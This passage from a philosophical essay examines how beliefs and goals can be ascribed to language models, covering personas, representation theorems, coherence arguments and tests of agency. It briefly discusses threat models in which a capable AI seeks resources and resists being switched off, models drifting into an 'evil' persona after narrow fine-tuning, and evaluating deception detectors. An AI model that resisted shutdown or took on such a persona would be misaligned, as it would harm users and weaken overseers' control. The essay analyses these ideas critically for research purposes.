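Beckmann and Butlin discuss a milder version of the conflict between conversations. One user credibly tells Aura about a recent event, and another, just as credibly, tells it something incompatible. If there is only one Aura, it believes both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the different beliefs are explained by different experiences, much as when a person believes different things at different times. This is reasonable for that case, but it doesn't account for the figures of 70% and 40%, which are based on the same weather data.

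Dividing the model into instances also explains away less incoherence than the table may suggest. Suppose a researcher opens two fresh conversations with identical instructions and data, and asks for the probability of rain in one and of a dry day in the other. The answers are 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%. Neither instance has contradicted itself, because each gave only one answer. But the instances were exact copies until the questions arrived, so each answer shows what the other instance would probably have said to the same question, allowing for random sampling. If this result is typical, each instance is disposed to give conflicting answers, and a good interpretation has to fit the answers it would have given as well as the one it gave. We can attribute the conflict to a difference between two believers only when the conversations have had different histories.

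### What would justify a division

Congdon doubts that even threads are real units, since engineers could in principle swap models at every token and still get sensible text. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of the single token, which depends on the preceding text and the weights that produced it. An entity that lasts for one token can't contradict itself. We could make the random rain assistant coherent in much the same way, by attributing its 300 answers to 300 believers who each spoke once. This repeats the table with 300 rows, with a believer in place of each row.

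Coherence alone can't justify a division, and even sensible proposals risk circularity. Coherence is one of Chalmers's criteria for deciding what we are talking to, along with persisting through the conversation, being a single unified system, actually producing the replies, and having the beliefs and desires it appears to have. If we choose the entity that holds the beliefs and goals partly because its answers agree, their agreement is no longer much of a test. We need to draw the boundary without first checking which answers conflict.

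One such test is whether information can cross the boundary. For example, we could show the divided assistant a new radar image during conversation and see whether its price and its advice also change. If one of them didn't, that wouldn't prove there were several agents, since people often update only some of the beliefs that new evidence bears on. The three tasks also share the weather data, the instructions and presumably nearly everything else the assistant knows. It is therefore simpler to ascribe these beliefs to one divided believer than to ascribe almost the same beliefs to three agents to explain a disagreement about rain. Two separate conversations are different, because what a user says in one is normally unavailable in the other, even if the answers agree. Smolin and Wilder propose measuring how closely the beliefs of the rival candidates match, and their experiment with branching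 a model's reasoning suggests that we should sometimes ascribe separate beliefs to individual instances.

By this test, a persona looks more like a personality than a separate believer. When a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, the model can still draw on everything the user said earlier. Beckmann and Butlin compare the shift to the case of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod passed through his brain. Gage kept his memories, and we ordinarily regard him as the same man. They accept that this counts against the view that each persona in a conversation is a new mind.

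Their better evidence for personas comes from inside the models. They edited the stored results of a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura, shifting only the part that distinguishes the assistant from other characters, and only in the model's own turns. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. So the persona has an identifiable cause that researchers can change without changing the conversation's words. The experiment is small and preliminary, and it doesn't show where one persona ends and another begins. In an earlier study of 275 roles in three open models, between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. That makes the space of characters fairly simple, but characters could still blend into one another without clear boundaries.

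Beckmann and Butlin therefore look for regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. Some evidence suggests that such regions exist. Training on bad medical advice and training to recommend extreme sports shifted models in very similar directions, towards the same "evil" persona, and a model that has become evil during a conversation is hard to steer back. If further work found clear boundaries between such regions, we could identify a persona without checking whether its opinions were consistent with each other.

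A familiar manner is also not enough to show that one believer was present in many conversations. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that listeners can recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo even when someone else is playing. Similarly, users may recognise Claude's character in a reply without knowing which entity, if any, was also present in earlier conversations.

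Different states may be best ascribed to different entities. Beliefs about what a user has said seem best ascribed to the conversation by default, because that information stays available throughout the conversation and normally isn't available outside it. Goals may be better ascribed to personas. Someone whose chatbot has drifted from the assistant persona into the evil one should expect it to give very different advice while still having access to everything they told it before.

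## The expected-utility maximiser as the fully coherent case

Of the four rain assistants, only the steady one gave answers that a single credence could explain, and it gave only three. An expected-utility maximiser would remain this consistent through any number of choices. For each option, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks an option with the highest total.

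In *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces philosophers' interest in the subject to the questions of how one ought to act and what an action reveals about the agent's mental states. Several famous theorems seem to answer the second question. They show that anyone whose choices obey certain rules chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, and some also assign the agent credences and values. The theorems are correct, but they do not show that an interpreter who knew enough of an agent's choices would have nothing left to guess about its mental states.

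### From choices to utilities

The best-known theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. "X ≽ Y" means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and "X ≻ Y" means that it strictly prefers X. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the agent is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four rules, or axioms:

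| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else |
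| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then for every p strictly between 0 and 1, pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |

An agent's preferences obey all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that X ≽ Y if and only if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

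EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. It only has to choose as if it did.

An observer can find the numbers by offering choices. Suppose an assistant, deciding on its user's behalf, ranks staying dry without an umbrella above carrying one, and carrying one above getting soaked. We can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. To place the umbrella between them, we offer the assistant a choice between the umbrella for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If the lottery carries a 10% chance of a soaking, the assistant accepts it. At 30% it prefers the umbrella, and at 20% it is indifferent. So the umbrella must have the same expected utility as the lottery at that point:

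u(umbrella) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

This indifference also predicts choices the assistant has not yet been offered, such as a coin toss between the umbrella and a soaking. By independence, we can replace the umbrella with the lottery the assistant considers equally good, which leaves a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The assistant should therefore be indifferent between the coin toss and a single lottery with those odds.

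The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 5 and then subtract 5, the three outcomes have utilities of 0, −1 and −5, which are the dollar losses used in the original umbrella problem. In general, au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b, and no other functions do. The ratios between differences in utility stay fixed. On either scale, the drop from the best outcome to the umbrella is a fifth of the drop from the best outcome to a soaking. But it is meaningless to say that one outcome is twice as good as another, and we can't use the numbers to compare how much two agents want something.

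People regularly break these rules. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people would take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but would also take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so by independence anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second.

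### From choices to credences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for dice but not for tomorrow's weather. In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to work out an agent's credences from its choices as well. He started with an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the agent prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't mind whether it gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. Then its credence in heads must be 1/2. An observer can use this even chance to measure the agent's utilities, then use the utilities to measure its other credences. If our assistant is indifferent between taking the umbrella and going without it, its credence in rain, c, must satisfy 0.8 = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0, so c is 0.2.

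The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in 1954. In his framework, an act is a rule that says which outcome follows in each possible state of the world. If an agent would rather have a ticket worth $1 if it rains than one worth $1 if the next ball out of an urn is red, it presumably thinks rain more likely than red. By changing the share of red balls, an observer can close in on its credence in rain. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences between acts meet his conditions, there is a unique probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique except for its scale and zero point, such that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when

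Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s))

where the sum runs over the states s. (Savage's own version needs infinitely many states, so it uses an integral.) The word "unique" is what makes the theorem so attractive to an interpreter.

### Different minds behind the same choices

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. The obvious reading is that its credence in rain is 1/2 and it values money equally in either weather, so each ticket has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. It would also be indifferent if its credence in rain were 2/3 and it valued money only half as much when it rains, perhaps because the market where it shops closes in wet weather. The rain ticket would then have an expected utility of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the dry ticket 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

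Offering more bets doesn't help. Take any bet that pays x dollars in rain and y dollars in dry weather:

- With a credence of 1/2 and equal values, its expected utility is x/2 + y/2.
- With a credence of 2/3 and money worth half as much in rain, it is (2/3)(x/2) + (1/3)y = x/3 + y/3.

The lower figure is always two-thirds of the upper one, so both readings rank every bet in the same order. Any credence c strictly between 0 and 1 will also fit, provided that a dollar in rain is worth (1 − c)/c times a dollar in dry weather.

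Even the steady assistant can be reinterpreted in this way. Its price of 70 cents and its advice to take the umbrella also fit a credence of 14/17, or about 0.82, if it values any outcome half as much in rain as in dry weather. Its instructions were supposed to rule out such odd values, but an observer is partly trying to find out whether it has the values in its instructions. The best evidence against the odd reading is that the assistant says 70% when asked, but this is evidence from speech, and it counts only if the assistant is reporting its credence.

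Savage's theorem picks out a single credence because it considers only utility functions on which an outcome is worth the same in every state. This restriction is substantial. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a remote country's politics who believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks this would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter. Anyone who tried to infer the expert's forecast from her bets would be badly misled.

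Some cases of this kind violate Savage's axioms. Baccelli discusses Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose Mr Smith thinks the two equally likely, and would become more cautious about money if she died, so that x dollars would then be worth √x to him instead of x. We offer him two bets with the same prize. One pays if she dies, and the other pays if she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw, which has a 10% chance overall. With a $100 prize, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think the 10% event more likely. With a $9 prize, the figures are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he seems to think the opposite. One of Savage's axioms requires that the size of the prize not affect which event an agent prefers to bet on. Mr Smith violates it, although there is nothing irrational about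 him. The agent who values money half as much in the rain violates none of the axioms, yet Savage's method gives the wrong credence.

Baccelli concludes that identifying beliefs in such cases requires preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we might ask the agent to suppose that the chance of rain is 1/2 and to say which ticket it would then prefer. An agent that valued money equally in rain and dry weather would still be indifferent, and one that valued it half as much in rain would prefer the dry ticket. We can easily ask a chatbot such questions, but its answers are stated preferences, which the theorems were supposed to let the interpreter do without.

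David Lewis had a more radical argument, which Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through with numbers. Take three ways the world might be that differ in nothing the agent could ever observe or do. They might differ only in what happens in some distant galaxy. Two interpretations assign the following credences and values:

| World | Credence, ordinary reading | Value, ordinary reading | Credence, twisted reading | Value, twisted reading |
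|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Both readings give the three worlds a total credence of 0.6 and an average value, weighted by credence, of 7. No evidence or action can separate the worlds, so both readings predict the same behaviour whatever the agent experiences. But on the ordinary reading the agent considers world 3 the most likely and the best of the three, while on the twisted reading it has ruled world 3 out and likes it least.

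Elliott sees no conflict between this argument and the theorems of Ramsey and Savage. The theorems start from a full ranking of acts, whereas a real choice shows only which of the available options the agent likes best. Savage's ranking has to cover every way of pairing states with outcomes, including an act that nobody can offer an assistant because it would leave the user soaked by rain on a dry day. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, a post on the same puzzle, examines how far even a full set of actual and counterfactual choices would narrow down an agent's credences and utilities.

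### Fitting the description and having the beliefs

Even if we solved these problems and found that one set of credences and utilities fitted an agent's choices perfectly, it wouldn't follow that the agent had them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

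They also imagine Sherlock Holmes as an expected-utility maximiser who suffers a blow to the head. The blow gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain course of action will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers and takes the course that keeps her safe. Anyone who uses a theorem to infer his beliefs and values from his preferences will still ascribe the old ones to him.

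The philosopher Alan Hájek has made a similar objection, and Lyle Zynda pointed out a related problem, that numbers that aren't probabilities can fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A credence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes about 1.3, and 0.9 becomes 8. The order is unchanged, so an agent with these degrees of belief and a suitably different rule for using them would make all the same choices. Zynda responded by treating as real only what the rival representations share, which is the agent's ranking of some things as more likely than others. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another.

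Anyone who wants to read an agent's credences off a representation theorem faces a dilemma. If the claim that the theorem's numbers are the agent's real credences is a claim about psychology, the evidence is against it, since people violate the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. If it is a definition, most people have no credences at all. Telling anyone to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, because everyone who had credences and utilities in this sense would already be doing so.

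Interpretationists can reasonably reply that a human teller, unlike the bank machine, would leave if the building caught fire and would want to be paid, so the description of the machine as a teller fits only if we look only at withdrawals. Interpretationists will also ask what makes the story about Holmes true. If the blow changed nothing that he would do, say or plan in any situation, then a new desire to see Adler in danger explains nothing about him, and the best theory of his behaviour would leave it out.

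Meacham and Weisberg anticipated this reply and object that it assumes a connection between beliefs, desires and preferences that the theorem doesn't provide. They are right, but interpretationists never needed the theorem to provide it. Interpretationists start from the premise that beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of behaviour, which people accept or reject for reasons independent of the theorem. The theorem only describes the case in which behaviour makes perfect sense.

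An interpretationist can also use more than choices. Lewis's own solution to his problem was his principle of charity. If the weather data pointed to an even chance of rain, and nothing suggested that the agent had less use for money on wet days, charity would favour a credence of 1/2 over 2/3. Elliott, who thinks Lewis's approach is basically right, adds that on Lewis's later view a state's typical role determines what it is. If Holmes's brain is in a state that normally makes people act like Moriarty, Lewis can say that Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs and is behaving abnormally. No deeper fact would settle any ties that remain, as with Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella. There may be more such ties with a language model than with a person, because it is much less clear what it would be reasonable for a model to want.

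### Whether capable systems must come close to the ideal

According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable AI would end up maximising expected utility, because otherwise it would lose things it values. The simplest illustration is the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and a dollar, and will pay 10 cents for any swap it likes. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, which leaves it with an apple and 70 cents. After two more rounds it has an apple and 10 cents. No utility function could describe these preferences, since the apple would have to score higher than the pear, the pear higher than the quince, and the quince higher than the apple.

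The general argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. It runs as follows:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility.

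Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove the opening premise. Critics have replied that no such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

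Completeness is the weak point, because an agent may lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose an assistant choosing a holiday for its user has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If it were indifferent, taking $10 off the price of the mountain holiday would make it prefer the mountains. If it still has no preference after the discount, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap. It prefers the cheaper mountain holiday to the full-price one, but can't rank either against the sea. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the sea holiday the same utility as both mountain holidays, which have different utilities.

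Such an assistant can avoid losing money by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it could swap the cheap mountain holiday for the sea and then the sea for the expensive mountain holiday, ending up $10 worse off for nothing, though its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Under the policy, it keeps the sea once it has given up the cheap mountain holiday. This is consistent with its preferences, since it never preferred the expensive mountain holiday to the sea. The policy works more generally, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. It would go on to a later choice only if something there was no worse than what it was giving up, so it always has an option the policy allows.

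The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness. Without that assumption, the fruit example still counts against circular preferences, but avoiding them is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility.

One reply to the critics is that every theorem has assumptions, and a short summary in English is bound to leave some out. Some theorems do derive substantial conclusions from the absence of money pumps. For example, if an agent puts a price on every possible switch between options, and no series of switches that ends where it began costs it money overall, then its preferences can't be circular. But an agent that can price every switch has no preferential gaps, so the theorem assumes the point in dispute. A better reply is that completeness may be a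 distraction, because coherence arguments don't show that a system has preferences in the first place. Anyone who wants to predict that AI will pursue goals has to argue for that separately.

An AI system with preferential gaps can have goals that don't fit on one scale, and an interpreter could easily miss them. Suppose an assistant books a mountain holiday one day and a seaside holiday the next, and a $10 discount doesn't change this pattern. Its choices look random, but it never books the mountain holiday at full price when the discounted one is available. In this it is like a committee that acts only on what all its members agree about. One member might score the discounted mountain holiday, the full-price one and the seaside holiday at 10, 9 and 5, while another scores them at 5, 4 and 10. Both members prefer the discounted mountain holiday to the full-price one, but they disagree about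 whether either is better than the seaside holiday.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that systems with preferences are under some pressure to become more coherent. She describes three ways this could happen: the system may reform itself, its makers or the process that selects it may favour coherence, or coherent systems may outcompete others. Rohin Shah had objected that no predictions about behaviour follow from coherence arguments, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace replies that what matters is whether the behaviour fits the preferences the system actually has.

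Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with extra morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that offers less than the $5 one did. The assistant may just like agreeing to things, but if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a couple happily sitting together and the other with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the arguing couple to drive off eventually. An interpretationist can accept this without appealing to anything beyond behaviour, because the two couples would behave differently later, or if someone offered to settle the argument.

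Grace expects a system that reforms itself to end up mostly unchanged but less conflicted. If it used to be indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve. This example suits her argument less well than the gym example does, because indifference that persists across that whole range looks like a preferential gap. The system could avoid losses by remembering what it had turned down, so it wouldn't need to settle on one number.

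The strength of the pressure towards coherence is unknown. According to AI Impacts, the risk of loss can change a system from within only if the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. It might instead decide that losing the money was fine, since it had approved of every trade. Grace observes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long. The makers of a commercial assistant would probably hear about a gym bill that was a dollar a week too high, but they would have much less reason to look for an inconsistency between two choices that the assistant hardly ever faces.

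## Why any behaviour fits some goal, and how fit can be measured

The assistant in Grace's gym example ended up paying $6 a week for less than it had once got for $5. This looks like a blunder only because we assume that the assistant cares about money and opening hours. If it wanted to make exactly that series of purchases, it did everything right. An observer can invent a goal like this for any behaviour, so fitting some goal is a weak test.

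### A goal for every twitch

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains how to construct such a goal. Start with a complete list of what a system would do after every possible history of the world so far. Then define a utility function that rewards the system for doing exactly that:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

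The system scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less, so the system maximises U. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a list of randomly generated actions. Nobody can exploit these agents, because it is hard to name anything they want and could lose.

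The fact that any behaviour fits some goal doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem's axioms are mostly about lotteries, and an observer who only watches what a system does never sees it rank two lotteries. The observer sees only that one history happened and others didn't, and putting the actual history at the top of the ranking is enough to make the preferences transitive.

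The construction depends on letting "outcomes" be whole histories. If outcomes were snapshots of the world at one moment, the agent that swapped its apple for a quince, a pear and then the same apple would have gained nothing and lost 30 cents. If outcomes are histories, the agent may have wanted to hold each fruit in turn. We can't rule out such preferences entirely, because people have them. Grace points out that an airline hasn't pumped money out of a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

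Shah was criticising an argument about dangerous AI that he used to hear often. The argument was that a superintelligent system would make no mistakes we could spot, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and would therefore try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The last step doesn't follow, because the twitching robot is also an expected-utility maximiser and does neither. Shah accepts that the argument works if we assume from the start that the system cares about something fairly simple. He and Grace largely came to agree on this in the discussion of her post.

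In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that something more basic was missing, namely an account of what it would mean for a real agent, as opposed to one in a theorem, to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. Grace's reply to Shah had appealed to the preferences a system actually has, but when she had to say what those were, she described a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is behaviour again. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but nobody knows how to count a real person's.

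Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that health points would be a great advance if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. An interpreter who wants to predict a system is more like the doctor than the liver's designer, so Ngo's objection is weaker here than it is against theories of how an AI works inside. The interpreter still needs a way to tell a useful utility function from one that Shah's method would produce.

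### One behaviour, opposite goals

Even if we exclude Shah's made-to-measure goals, almost any goal can still fit a system's behaviour, because we also have to decide how good the system is at pursuing its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent using a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function scores what the agent might do in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All of the agent's skill, biases and stupidity are in the planner. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

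The steady rain assistant prices its bets well and keeps its user dry. Here are three explanations that fit everything it does:

- It wants to make money and keep its user dry, and it chooses the best means (planner p, reward R).
- It wants to lose money and soak its user, and it always chooses the worst means to its ends (planner −p, reward −R).
- It wants nothing, and gives these answers whatever its reward function is (a planner that always outputs π, reward 0).

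Given any reward function, the planner −p behaves as p would if given the negative of that function. So −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R.

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action. Changing the assistant's instructions doesn't help either. If we told it to lose money on its bets and it did, someone who favoured the perverse reading could say we had given it a desire to win.

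Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of these readings by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one, which is the standard mathematical measure. By this measure, the perverse reading is about as simple as the sensible one, though most people would call it needlessly complicated, because the two differ by only two minus signs. No planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can together be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The "wants nothing" pair is the policy with a line or two of code added, so it is among the simplest pairs.

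The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour may well be longer than the empty one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates what these people wanted from their mistake has to include the size of the mistake in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and all their results assume a reasonable programming language, since a perverse enough one could make any explanation short. The argument also seems weaker for a machine that plans well. The shortest program that reproduces a chess computer's moves may itself be a search for winning moves, and then the sensible explanation would be about as short as the empty one. Length still wouldn't distinguish it from the explanation that the computer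 is trying to lose and failing.

People do agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about likely goals and reasonable behaviour, which we didn't get from observation. Two examples are the interpretationist's premise that beliefs and desires make behaviour rational and Lewis's principle of charity. Either one rules out the interpretation that an assistant always acts against its own goals. They help less with the boy who gave too little change at the lemonade stand, because we are unsure how good he is at sums.

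The problem is worse with language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets us guess the third. With animals we usually know the desires. An animal probably wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can work out from a dog's behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate of food. We are often unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. We might say that it wants to do well at whatever its training rewarded, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which we don't expect animals to think about.

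A language model's beliefs are hard to identify because they shift with the prompt. When an experimenter describes a new situation to see how the model's behaviour changes, the description may change the model's beliefs or may only prompt it to play a part. In ordinary conversation, there is also no clear distinction between what a model says and what it does. If a person says one thing and does another, we can usually judge what they believe by what they do. If a chatbot makes two contradictory statements, we can't choose between them this way because both are text.

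### Making the test harder to pass

An observer can start by limiting which goals to consider. The utility function in Shah's construction refers directly to the system's own actions, so we could consider only goals about something else. If we considered only goals about the position of the furniture, a twitching robot's twitching would serve none of them. For the rain assistants, we could allow goals about the user's comfort and money but none about which words the assistant produces. This restriction will make us miss some real goals. A dancer, for example, wants to make certain movements, and an AI system's goals may not be about the things we thought to list.

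A complexity penalty counts against goals that merely list what a system does. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, imagines sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one that scores highest on a utility function built to favour what the robot actually does. The second program is much longer but predicts nothing more. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, since any language can include a translator for any other. As we have seen, though, a complexity penalty can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

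The goal also has to predict cases that the observer didn't use to find it. "It wants to do whatever it does" doesn't predict the robot's next move. Fernandez compares this to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. In a proper test, the observer uses some of the responses to settle on a set of beliefs and goals, writes down what these imply for situations not yet examined, and only then checks those situations. For example, we can use the steady assistant's instructions and its statement that rain is 70% likely to predict what it will pay for the ticket and whether it will recommend the umbrella. Researchers have used the same procedure on language models, inferring a belief from some decisions and using it to predict others.

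The new cases need to be ones where the competing explanations predict different behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden. Perhaps it wants its owner to believe that it needs to go, or perhaps it has learned that whining opens doors. Both explanations predict that it will whine again tomorrow, so watching it for a hundred more mornings wouldn't help much in choosing between them. They make different predictions if the owner is plainly sceptical. A dog trying to change its owner's mind should give up or try something else, while a dog with a habit should go on whining.

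The dog also shows why we need to compare any goal with an explanation without goals. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser is more efficient than modelling it as a mechanism. By this test, chess programs are goal-directed and bottle caps are not. "More efficient" could mean that the prediction takes us less effort, or that the program making it is shorter. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptop's behaviour best by supposing that it has a goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to measuring efficiency by effort, but a weaker one to measuring it by length, because length, like Dennett's test for real patterns, doesn't depend on who is predicting.

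### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, express the comparison with a goal-free description as a probability. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by how it reacts to its inputs, and an agent when we describe it by a goal and work out its actions from that. A falling stone is easiest to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a device description would need an enormous list of numbers.

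Let G be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and D its probability averaged over all the candidate devices. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

Each agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

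Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could react only to what was in the next square and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles, the formula classified it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 900 to 1. The formula still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle followed the walls, a rule for turning at walls predicted its path far better than any of the four goals did, even though it might seem to have a goal.

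In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model with one fixed goal did worse than the device model, but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal did much better than either. An observer could abuse this freedom by adding a change of goal at every step. Orseau and colleagues prevent this by making changes improbable, so each one lowers the probability of the whole explanation.

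Their formulas are simple enough to try on the rain assistants. Suppose users bring each assistant 20 different decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, dry the washing indoors or cover a bicycle. Each time, the assistant must advise for or against the precaution, and one answer is better for the user given the weather data. In ten cases the user mentions getting soaked, and in the other ten the user mentions the nuisance of the precaution. The precaution is the better choice in five cases of each kind.

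With two options, the averaging over ε has a neat result. If k of n answers fall into one category and the rest into the other, the probability of that particular sequence is

k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

For an agent that wants to spare its user trouble, we sort all 20 answers into better and worse and apply the formula once. For a device, we sort the answers into "take the precaution" and "don't", apply the formula separately in each context the device reacts to, and multiply the results. We give equal weight to two devices, one that reacts only to the user's words and one that reacts separately to each of the 20 decisions. The steady assistant always gives the better answer, while the swayed assistant follows the user's words. We assume the random assistant gets exactly half the answers right and recommends the precaution five times in each group of ten, about what coin tosses would produce.

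| Assistant | Agent sparing its user trouble | Device reacting to words | Device with 20 habits | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in 21 | 1 in 7.7 million | 1 in 1.05 million | 99.999% |
| Random | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 7.7 million | 1 in 1.05 million | 32% |
| Swayed | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 121 | 1 in 1.05 million | 0.006% |

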